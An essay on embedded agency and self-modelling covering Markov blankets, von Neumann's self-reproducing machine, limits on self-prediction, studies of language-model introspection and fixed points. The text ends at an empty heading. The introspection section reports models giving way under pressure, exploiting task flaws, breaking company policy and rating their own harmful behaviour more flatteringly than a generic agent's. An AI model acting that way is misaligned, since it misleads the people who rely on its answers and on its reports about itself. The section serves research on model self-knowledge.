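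### Living systems that make their own edge

Maturana and Varela argued that a living system draws its own boundary. A cell's metabolism produces the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. They called such a system autopoietic, because its processes keep producing the components that carry out those processes. A thermostat doesn't make its own casing, and an engineer can choose whether to count the casing, the wiring or the heater as part of it.

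On this view, an organism maintains its whole organization, not just a list of essential variables. Virgo and colleagues leave the mathematics of this to future work, but they suggest that G might consist of all the states in which the system still exists. For living things, that would replace the observer's choice of goal with something closer to a biological fact.

It would not settle the boundary, because someone has to write down the agent's states X before defining G. A cell constantly takes in and expels molecules, so the same molecule can belong to the environment at one time and to the agent at another. The two machines in the theorem can exchange signals but not parts. Someone also has to decide what counts as "still exists", such as whether the regulator survives when a caterpillar breaks down much of its body to become a moth.

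Maturana and Varela are right that the membrane forms whether or not anyone observes it. An observer could draw the boundary through the middle of the nucleus and still apply the theorem, but would miss why the cell holds together. So autopoiesis gives a good reason to prefer some boundaries to others, but it doesn't provide a procedure for finding them, at least not in a form that fits the theorem.

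### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle defines the boundary statistically. Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to try to remove the approximations from a 2019 version of the principle. They see a resemblance between the two arguments but do not know whether the two are exactly related.

Friston's definition relies on the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of probabilities. A variable's blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. The alarm reacts to movement, which a burglar or a cat might cause, and sometimes to a power surge. If it goes off, a neighbour may telephone. The blanket of "movement" is its causes (the burglar and the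 cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). The surge belongs because, once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely. The neighbour's call is outside the blanket because it adds no information about movement for someone who already knows whether the alarm went off.

Friston divided the states of the world into internal states μ, external states η and blanket states b, which consist of an organism's sensory and active states. The blanket condition is

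p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) claims that every living system has a Markov blanket, which defines its boundary in a statistical sense. Given the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside. In a bacterium, the blanket's sensory states might be those of the membrane, and its active states those of the filaments beneath the membrane.

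In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) summarize how the principle gets from the boundary to a theory of inference. They first define a "thing" as something with a Markov blanket and assume that it has reached a steady state, in which the probabilities of its states no longer change. They then note that each blanket state corresponds to both an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. This pairing lets us read the average internal state as a belief about the outside.

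Variational free energy measures how well such a belief fits:

F = −ln p(μ, b) + D.

The first term, called surprisal, is large when the organism's state is improbable. D measures the gap between the attributed belief and the correct distribution over external states. Since D is never negative, F is never lower than the surprisal. According to the principle, the internal and active states change, on average, roughly as if they were reducing F, so the organism appears to infer the causes of its sensations.

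### Memory, spots and a knee

The blanket condition is stricter than it looks, because it applies to the states at a single moment. Suppose someone turns over a hidden coin only very rarely, and a sensor reads it correctly four times in five. The sensor is the blanket, and the agent's internal state is a memory of the previous reading. The coin affects the memory only through the sensor. If the sensor now shows heads, the probability that the coin is heads is 0.80, but if the memory also shows heads, it rises to 0.94. The condition fails because the memory holds information about the coin that the sensor's present reading does not, which is also why the memory is useful.

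Friston's earlier work defined the blanket by what influences what, so that inside and outside affect each other only through it. Later versions used the statistical condition. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) used counterexamples to prove that, in general, neither definition implies the other. It also gave a counterexample to the central lemma of the 2013 version, but left open whether the argument could be repaired.

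Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but none was fatal. They explained that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, which early papers had not made explicit, and that the interpretation as inference emerges only on average. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means we can no longer expect to find a blanket wherever there is an organism, because having one is now part of the definition of a thing.

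In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often both conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. They found that the conditions hold only for a very narrow range of parameters and force a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. They also objected to the reliance on averages. A population may on average maximize some measure of evolutionary fitness, but that does little to predict what one animal with its own history will do next.

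Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that Aguilera and colleagues had found an ambiguity but argued that they had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, went further and conceded that the usual version, which describes states at a single moment, is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version describing whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. That version would handle the coin example, because the memory adds no information once the sensor's full history is known. But its boundary would include the boundary's own past, which makes it very different from a cell membrane.

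Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the condition on a simulated chemical system whose spots grow, divide, compete and die. He took the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket and compared the concentrations just outside and inside the spot over about 96,000 observations. Knowing the flow made the two concentrations 73 per cent more dependent on each other. This is because the flow depends on the difference between them, so someone who knows the flow can work out one concentration from the other, just as someone who knows the age gap between two sisters can work out one's age from the other's.

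Knowing the concentration at the spot's edge instead reduced the dependence between inside and outside by only 19 per cent. Separating them took a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius. Pearson then drew disks of the same size where there was no spot, and a thinner band was enough to separate those from their surroundings. So this sort of blanket results from diffusion and can't be used to identify organisms. He also calculated a free energy for the spots, which rose before each division and fell afterwards, although the equations don't include any inference. His simulation leaves out the random fluctuations that Friston's theory assumes. It also covers only single moments, so the path version of the theory remains untested.

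Bruineberg and colleagues point out that even a perfect blanket depends on a choice by the observer, who can find it only after deciding which variables are internal. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex, in which a signal from the spinal cord makes the leg kick. Either a command from the brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can cause that signal. If the observer treats the brain's command as the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal signal and also the signal's other cause, the hammer, which few people would count as part of the patient's boundary.

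Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the literature has conflated two ideas. "Pearl blankets" are features of a scientist's model, and the mathematics supports them. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, which requires further philosophical premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but prefer a continuum between the two uses. Some researchers who work with the principle had already given up the idea of a single boundary. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as a nearly endless nest of blankets within blankets, whose limits are "essentially relative and variable".

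*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, reverses the order of explanation. It starts from organizational closure, an idea close to autopoiesis in which an organism's processes depend on and sustain one another, and treats Markov blankets as a way to redescribe the result. This order seems better because a blanket can show that two sets of variables are independent once a third is known, but not why those particular sets matter.

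### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), avoid the question of the boundary almost entirely. They start from AIXI and remove its separation from the world in stages. They first place the agent's program and memory in the environment, which can then read, change or destroy them. An outside computer still runs the program, so they remove that too and let the environment do all the computing. The agent becomes a pattern in the world, and everything that happens to it, including its "thinking", follows the world's laws.

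The value of such an agent is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})]$$

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and π_{<t} is its history before then. The function ρ gives the probability that the world will produce π_t after that history. The utility u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step t. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no actions or observations, and the only choice is the initial program π₁, which must fit within a fixed number of bits. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

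Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a grid of cells that follow simple rules, as in John Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it.

Suppose a glider arrives once every ten steps on average. A bare heart lasts about ten steps, and a heart behind a wall that can absorb one glider lasts about twenty. The formula ranks the walled design higher without anyone having to decide whether the wall is part of the agent. The heart may even drift away from its original square. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary may blur or disappear once the agent starts interacting with the world, and they list "What is an agent?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss.

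This is the closest formal account so far to the situation of Emmy, the embedded agent of Demski and Garrabrant. The agent is mortal, has no reserved channels, and has only the computing power the world provides. Orseau and Ring also sidestep self-reference. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so it seems to need to account for its own calculation. Their formula leaves the agent to handle this. It scores each candidate by what happens, and the best candidate will deal with self-reference as far as doing so improves its score in its world.

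But the formula describes a designer's problem. The designer supplies the utility, the weights and the probabilities ρ, and compares every possible initial program from outside. The winning agent need not contain the utility function in any form. Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the environment must have produced the agent through them, but the formula doesn't model how the programmers choose. They also admit that people know far too little about ρ, which amounts to the universe, to solve the equation.

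### What the observer contributes

In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) argued that "a brain is required to write a theory of a brain", so a complete theory of the brain has to account for its own writing. He thought scientists had left observers out of their descriptions because they feared paradox. He also argued that nobody can prove whether an observer is apart from the universe or part of it, so people are free to choose between these views and are responsible for their choice. This ethical position doesn't yield any limit on what an observer inside the world can know or do.

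Bringing in the observer let Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, with none of the exceptions that Conant and Ashby had to allow. But the observer appears in the theorem only as a choice of boundary, goal and regulating set. It has no states of its own and no limits on what it can see, and the proof would still hold without any mention of it. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the observer is Alexei, who stands outside the system and watches Emmy, who is part of it.

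So far, the main result of including the observer is a caution that anyone who claims a system has a model of its world should state the boundary, the goal and the regulating set. Two people who disagree can then check which of these they disagree about. Virgo and colleagues mention that one could try to remove the observer by studying every possible division, goal and way of achieving it. Such a study would also need a way to rank the answers, because every agent satisfies the goal that includes everything.

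An embedded agent can't leave these choices to someone else. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that an agent needs a representation of its own boundary to work out what its actions have caused. For example, a computer that cools a data centre has to distinguish a temperature rise caused by the weather from one caused by its own processors. The five-temperature thermostat is much too small to do this, because it has only one bit, and specifying a set of the ten possible joint states of thermostat and room takes ten bits.

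## Whether a system can hold a complete model of itself

A thermostat with one bit of memory has no room for a full account of itself. Whether a larger machine does depends on whether the account must cover its rules, its present state or its future behaviour. The rules determine how the machine goes from one state to the next. The present state is the current condition of all its parts, and the future behaviour is what results from applying the rules to that state. For a pocket calculator, the rules fit on a circuit diagram, the state includes the digits now in its memory, and the behaviour includes the answer to a sum someone has just typed in.

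A machine can contain a complete description of its own rules, and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how by 1948. It usually can't hold a complete description of its present state, because that description would be too large. Its ability to predict its own future behaviour also has limits that more memory would not remove.

### A machine that carries its own plans

Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated animals. Yet von Neumann began with a reason to think that machines could not reproduce. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it, plus the equipment to carry out the description, so it should be more complicated than anything it can build.

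In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948, he resolved the conflict with an imaginary machine. It floats in a reservoir that contains large numbers of about a dozen kinds of elementary part. It has three components:

- A is a constructor. Given an instruction that describes any machine, it collects parts and builds that machine.
- B is a copier. Given any instruction, it makes a second one exactly like it.
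- C is a controller. It has A build the machine that the instruction describes, has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

A, B and C together form a machine, D. Someone writes an instruction that describes D and inserts it into D, which makes a larger machine, E. When E runs, A builds another D, B copies the instruction, and C puts the copy inside the new D, which makes a second E.

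The instruction describes D, which does not include the instruction, so the instruction never has to describe itself. Von Neumann pointed out that "no vicious circle is involved", because D is complete before anyone writes the instruction. The machine then uses the instruction twice. A follows it as a set of orders, and B copies it without interpreting it.

The same design allows a kind of evolution. If the instruction describes D plus some other device F, the machine reproduces itself and builds an F as well. If the part of the instruction about F contains an error, the machine builds an altered F, but it can still reproduce and will pass the error on. Von Neumann inferred a threshold of complication below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build their equals or better.

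Von Neumann later replaced the reservoir with a grid of cells that follow fixed rules. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, the description lies outside the machine in a row of cells. The machine reads the row through a loop that it can extend, so a machine of fixed size can use a description of any length. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (Kauffman, 2015) reduces the scheme to the rule that a builder given a blueprint produces the thing described with the blueprint attached, so a builder given its own blueprint reproduces itself.

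Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, E, contains a complete description of its own design, but this gives it very little self-knowledge. Its constructor, A, follows the description just as it would follow instructions for building a crane, and no part of E identifies the description as its own. To have a self-model, a machine would also have to use the description to draw conclusions about itself.

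### Programs that can read themselves

Programs can do this. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own text and takes its name from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in English:

Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the first sentence will write out the whole text again. The quoted sentence corresponds to von Neumann's instruction, and the unquoted one to the machine that uses it.

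In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene had proved something much more general, now known as the recursion theorem. Let g be any computable procedure that takes a program and some further input y. Then there is a program p such that, for every y,

p(y) = g(p, y).

p can do with its own text anything a computer can do with a text. For example, if g counts the characters in a program, p outputs its own length. If g searches for a certain kind of error, p searches itself for that error.

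The construction is short. For any program x that takes two inputs, let d(x) be the program that receives y and runs x on the pair (x, y). Producing d(x) from x is a mechanical piece of editing. Now let q be the program that receives x and y and computes g(d(x), y), and let p be d(q). Then

p(y) = q(q, y) = g(d(q), y) = g(p, y).

The program q appears twice in the second expression, once as the program that runs and once as the text it works on, which is von Neumann's double use of the description.

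Under the theorem, p has its own text by construction, without inspecting the machine that runs it. A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's essay similarly argued that an AI system might know its source code perfectly but could not know its hardware perfectly. If a fault changes an instruction in memory, the description may no longer match the program. A machine can discover the damage by comparing itself with its description, but it has to inspect its present state, which the description does not contain.

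### Rosen's paradox and Löfgren's answer

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing automaton was inconsistent. He treated an automaton as a function that turns inputs into products. A self-reproducing automaton would be one of its own products, so the function would belong to its own range. But one must specify a function's range before defining the function, and this range cannot be specified until the function is defined.

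The logician Lars Löfgren, one of von Foerster's guests at Illinois, showed that the difficulty came from an optional axiom. Set theorists represent a function f as a set of ordered pairs, each consisting of an input and an output. The usual definition of the pair (a, f) is the set {{a}, {a, f}}. If f produces itself from the input a, we get a loop of membership:

f ∈ {a, f} ∈ (a, f) ∈ f.

The axiom of restriction forbids such loops. But Löfgren (1968) explains in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction* that the other axioms of ordinary set theory neither imply this axiom nor contradict it. Rosen was therefore right only about theories that include the axiom. Löfgren's extreme case is an object π whose only member is itself, so that π = {π}. In a suitable set theory, assuming that such an object exists creates no new contradiction.

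This answers Rosen, but von Neumann's machine can be defended without it, because the machine only has to produce another machine, which is a physical object, and not the mathematical function that describes its own behaviour. Its parts and its reservoir are also given in advance. Löfgren reserved the term "complete self-reproduction" for a process in which nothing is given in advance, and noted that ordinary biological self-reproduction raises no logical difficulty, which is easy to show from Kleene's theorem. He thought complete self-reproduction mattered mainly to formal theories of evolution. It is hard to see what it adds for someone designing an embedded agent.

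### Eight states for 256

Suppose a closed world consists of eight bits, and an agent occupies three of them. The world has 256 possible states and the agent has eight. Each of the agent's states therefore occurs in 32 different states of the world. When the agent is in state 101, it cannot distinguish between those 32, because it would have to be in a different state for each. To have a different state for every state of the world, the agent would need all eight bits, which would make it the whole world.

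The argument assumes that all 256 combinations can occur. If the agent's three bits always matched three of the five outside, the world would have only 32 possible states, and the agent's state would narrow them down to four. If the agent's bits also determined the other two outside bits, the world would have only eight possible states, one for each state of the agent. So a small part can represent the whole exactly, but only if nothing else in the world can vary independently of it.

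The same calculation applies to self-models. An agent that uses two of its three bits to model itself has only four marks to represent its eight states. Demski and Garrabrant meant this when they wrote that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". They were discussing models that include every detail, and they are right about the agent's present state, unless some of its parts are redundant. They would be wrong about its rules, as von Neumann's machine shows. MIRI's essay on world-models similarly allows that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

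A machine can also describe some of its particular states in full. A 1,000-bit memory could contain a short program that prints all 1,000 bits, including the program itself. But fewer than one in a thousand of the possible contents have a description that saves more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible contents. An engineer can therefore start a machine in a state that contains a full description of itself, but the machine will soon move to one that does not.

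One reader of Demski and Garrabrant objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a perfect copy of the whole can fit inside a part. Another reader replied that this requires infinite sets. The even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, yet the two sets can be matched one for one by pairing each whole number with its double. A finite set can't be matched with a part of itself in this way. A map of a park, spread on the ground in that park, should include a tiny map of itself, and a tinier one inside that, but on real paper the copies soon shrink to a speck of ink. The fractal is a good counterexample to the claim that no part can ever mirror the whole, but it doesn't show that a computer with finite memory can hold a complete copy of itself in one part of that memory.

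The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a version of the limit that does not depend on counting. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), he considered a measuring apparatus that is part of the system it measures. He assumed that at least two states of the whole system leave the apparatus in the same state, and that any reading of the whole system must be consistent with the state the apparatus is in when it gives that reading. Under these assumptions, the apparatus cannot distinguish all the present states of the system, whether the physics is classical or quantum, deterministic or random.

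In the eight-bit world, the two states of the world could both have the agent at 101, with the five outside bits at 00000 in one and 00001 in the other. The agent is in the same state both times, so any reading it gives must also be the same, though someone outside could tell the two apart. Breuer's theorem also covers infinite systems, but it doesn't apply to the fractal, which breaks his first assumption. If the miniature fixes every detail of the whole, no two states of the whole can share the same miniature.

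### Predicting what one will do next

A machine that contained a description of its own rules and state would still have to calculate what it was going to do. In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine could predict all its own future states, even in a world governed by Newton's laws. One of his reasons was that the machine could never bring its information about itself up to date. He compared it to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write about his life than to live it.

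If a machine could record the condition of a thousand of its parts each second, but doing so changed a thousand parts of its memory, it would have as much left to record after each second as before. An outside machine could supply the missing information, but receiving it would change the state it described. Predictions that change the act they predict raise further problems.

Popper concluded that classical physics is indeterministic, in the unusual sense that no predictor inside the world could foresee every event. The laws could still fix everything a machine will do, even if nothing in the world could calculate it in time. His argument also concerns a complete and precise description of the machine's physical state, so it doesn't rule out a machine predicting one particular result early. For example, a program that is about to add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time,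 could first use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to calculate that the total will be 500,000,500,000.

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert removed nearly all the assumptions about physics. He defined an inference device as anything with a set-up, such as a typed question, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to whether it has that value. The guarantee must hold in every possible history of the world that contains that set-up.

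Suppose two devices each have a lamp that is on for yes and off for no. If the first can infer the second's conclusion, it has a setting that makes the two lamps match. If the second can infer the first's conclusion, it can also answer "Is the other lamp off?", so it has a setting that makes the lamps differ. If people can choose the two settings independently, they can choose both at once, and the lamps would have to match and differ at the same time, which is impossible. So at most one of the two devices can infer the other's conclusion. By similar reasoning, no device can infer its own conclusion.

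Wolpert's proof does not depend on speed, memory or the laws of nature, and it applies to observing and remembering as much as to predicting. It assumes that each device must always be right and that the settings can be chosen freely. Two devices could both be right about each other nearly all the time if the pair of settings for which they cannot both be right was rare.

### What a smaller self-model can do

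These limits apply to complete self-models, which an agent seldom needs. The computer that cools a data centre has to separate its own heat from the weather's, and for that it may need only one number, the warming caused by each extra kilowatt it draws. If that number is 0.2 °C, and the computer has drawn ten more kilowatts while the room warmed by 3 °C, it can attribute 2 °C to itself and look for another cause of the remaining 1 °C.

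A small self-model can also cover a large state. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from the contents of its memory. With a good 32-bit checksum, a computer can detect random damage to a million bits of memory, missing only about one case in four billion. The checksum doesn't contain the million bits or show what the damage was.

An estimate of future behaviour is often good enough. A program that sorts lists can predict from past run times, without doing the sort, that a list of two million names will take slightly more than twice as long as one of one million.

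Von Neumann gave similar advice when colleagues asked him about machines that correct their own errors. He warned that a second machine could watch the first, but nothing would check the second machine's errors, and if a third were added, it would go unchecked too. It could still be worth supervising the components that fail most often. He added that a designer only needs to foresee the types of error that might occur. For example, an armour plate that can withstand a certain force will do so even if the gun is a new kind.

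### Whether language models know themselves

A large language model with a reliable self-model could help developers by predicting how it would act in situations that are too expensive or dangerous to test. But a correct prediction does not show self-knowledge, because it could come from general knowledge of how AI systems usually behave. Researchers therefore look for what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with hunger, which a person can notice without observing their own behaviour. A model with privileged access should have information about itself that another model with the same outside evidence would lack.

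*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) applied this test to a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature had been high or low. Other models, shown only the prompt and the sentence, judged equally well. The model had apparently relied on clues in the text. When asked for a factual sentence, for example, it tended to report a low temperature.

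An earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on the same record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first model's results suggested it was using information its behaviour alone did not reveal. But its advantage over the second was often limited to simple tasks.

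Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, compiled nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked whether a misleading sentence would change their answer to a simple arithmetic problem. Both answered no. When the researchers added the sentence, the answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. Training improved the scores of three families of open models, but it didn't consistently make a model the best predictor of its own behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although another pair of models showed some advantage for self-prediction.

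The broadest test is Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). They measured how often 12 models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, exploiting flaws in a task or breaking a company's policy. They then asked the models to predict these rates in different situations. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

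| Source of the prediction | Information available | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, as outside analyst | The same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
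| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No questions asked | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself never produced better answers than asking it about AI agents in general, and the answers were more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour as 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a generic agent's. The frontier models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at knowing themselves than the smaller ones.

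The models may have failed the test of academic ability because there was little distinctive to know, since only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to a model. That explanation doesn't fit the tests of company policy, where the figure was as high as 97 per cent. But those tests involve long interactions, and the models saw only how each one began, so some of the failure may come from the difficulty of forecasting. When models predicted their own behaviour from the exact questions, their predictions contained a little information that the other models' behaviour did not.

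Evidence of privileged access is stronger for single answers than for general tendencies. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. At first, probes on other models' activity did about as well, because models mostly get the same questions right and wrong. On questions where the models differed, a probe on the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. The researchers suggest that this is because recalling a fact depends on what the particular model has stored. Their result shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but a probe can read things that the model can't report.

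*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests how well a model's explanation of one answer helps a predictor guess the model's responses to related questions. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible reason for the difference. While a model produces an answer, its internal activity may encode properties of that answer, which the model could learn to read through training. But its tendency to give way under pressure spans many situations and results from its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes, so no single moment of activity need contain it. In the terms used earlier, the tendency is a consequence of the system's rules, and a system can follow its rules without having worked out their consequences.

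Other experiments concern a model's present state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a pattern representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Some models did, but not reliably. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. They found features in its middle layers that respond to many kinds of injected pattern. These features suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no.

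Before its final training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it gave no false alarms but detected few injections. When the researchers disabled the part of its activity associated with refusing requests, detection at one strength of injection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. The share of injections it both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. The model had apparently learned to deny having thoughts, which hid some of its ability to detect injections.

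Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the ability amounts to introspection. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but used a prompt saying the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these as injections. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when given a separate answer option for each. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual without representing what has happened to their own states. They point out that a rule that raised an alarm whenever activity exceeded some threshold could pass the original test. Such an alarm, like a checksum, would be useful but would give a machine very little information about itself.

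Reviewers are similarly cautious. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents privileged access as a hypothesis and notes that some studies, including work on temperature, reported negative results.

Training a model on its own behaviour might give it the self-knowledge it lacks, but it also changes the model. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before training. Zeng and colleagues tested for the same problem by measuring behaviour again during training and updating the correct answers to match. This made no significant difference, probably because their training changed the models only slightly.

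## Predictions and descriptions that refer to themselves

A language model that learns to predict its own behaviour may then behave differently, so a useful prediction has to remain true after the model learns it. Similarly, a truth value for the sentence "This sentence is false" has to be consistent with what the sentence says, but neither value is, because assuming either one implies the other.

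Both cases fit the equation x = F(x), where x is a claim or a value and F(x) is the result of asserting it, acting on it or feeding it back in. Mathematicians call a solution a fixed point, because F leaves it unchanged. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the liar sentence becomes x = 1 − x. Many logicians had treated such sentences as defects to keep out of a language, but cyberneticians asked whether the equation has a solution and, if not, which values could be added to give it one.

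### Halve and add one

Von Foerster illustrated the idea with the instruction "halve and add one", or F(x) = x/2 + 1. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75. Each step halves the distance to 2, and starting from 2 gives 2 every time. The hundredth result is so close to 2 that someone who sees only that number has no practical way to tell where the series began.

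Von Foerster saw perception as a process of this kind. As Rocha (1996) explains in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, each observation results from an operation on the previous one. The operation includes everything the observer does in between, such as turning a cup around and looking at it again. If the observations become stable, the observer calls the result an object. Von Foerster borrowed the mathematical term "eigenvalue" for this result, and Kauffman uses "eigenform" for fixed points that need not be numbers.

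An operation can have no fixed point or several, and repeating it may not lead to any of them:

| Operation | Fixed points among real numbers | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Halve and add one | 2 | Approaches 2 from any start |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/2 | Alternates between two values, unless it starts at 1/2 |
| Square | 0 and 1 | Approaches 0 from any start between −1 and 1, and grows without limit from beyond them |
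| Add one | None | Grows without limit |

In 1922 the mathematician Stefan Banach proved a theorem that covers the first row. If an operation on the real numbers always shrinks the distance between two values by at least some fixed proportion, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the operation from any starting value approaches that point. Subtracting from 1 doesn't change the distance between values, so the theorem does not apply to that operation.

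Rocha writes that the solutions to von Foerster's equation do not strictly exist, because the equation has no starting observation. This is too strong for "halve and add one", whose fixed point is 2 whatever the starting value. It applies better to squaring, where the result depends on the starting value. Von Foerster also claimed that eigenvalues are discrete even when observations vary continuously. That is not true of fixed points in general, since the operation "remove any minus sign" leaves every positive number unchanged.

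### Making room for a solution

The equation x = 1 − x has no solution if x must be 0 or 1, but it has one if x can also be 1/2. In 1975 Varela extended a logical calculus by George Spencer-Brown in a similar way, adding a third value for expressions that contradict themselves. Negation leaves this value unchanged, so it solves "x = not x". The rules for "not" and "or" can be written with numbers. If true is 1, false is 0 and the third value is 1/2, then "not x" is 1 − x and "x or y" is the larger of the two numbers.

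The drawback is that "x or not x" is no longer always true, since it takes the third value when x does. The third value also doesn't resolve every paradox. If "This sentence is not true" had the third value, it would not be true, because the third value is not truth, and that would make it true. Varela's calculus avoids this contradiction only because its operations cannot express the stronger kind of negation the sentence uses.

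*Eigenforms and Quantum Physics* (Kauffman, 2011) gives an example from algebra. Repeatedly applying the operation −1/x to 1 gives results that alternate between −1 and +1. A fixed point would have to satisfy x² = −1, which no real number does, but the imaginary number i does. Kauffman constructs i from the alternation, as the pair (+1, −1) together with a shift of one step in time. Multiplying this combination by itself gives −1. He also considers an operation that draws a box around whatever it receives. Any finite nest of boxes gains a box each time, but an infinite nest would be unchanged. Nobody can draw the infinite nest, so in both examples the fixed point lies outside the collection of things the operation started with.

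A construction that Kauffman credits to the logicians Alonzo Church and Haskell Curry gives every operator a fixed point. It needs a collection in which each element can also act on the others and on itself. Write ab for the result of a acting on b, and assume that for every formula built this way, some element has exactly that effect. For any operator a, there is then an element G such that

Gx = a(xx).

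G lets x act on itself and applies a to the result. If G acts on G, the formula becomes

GG = a(GG),

so GG is a fixed point of a. Like von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and Kleene's recursion theorem, the construction uses one description in two roles.

The construction always produces an expression, but showing that the expression has a value of the desired kind takes a separate proof. If a is "halve and add one", GG unfolds into 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 2. If a is "add one", then GG = GG + 1, which no number satisfies, and a computer evaluating GG would keep adding ones forever. If a is negation, GG is its own negation, so the collection cannot consist of ordinary true and false statements.

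### Telling people what they will do

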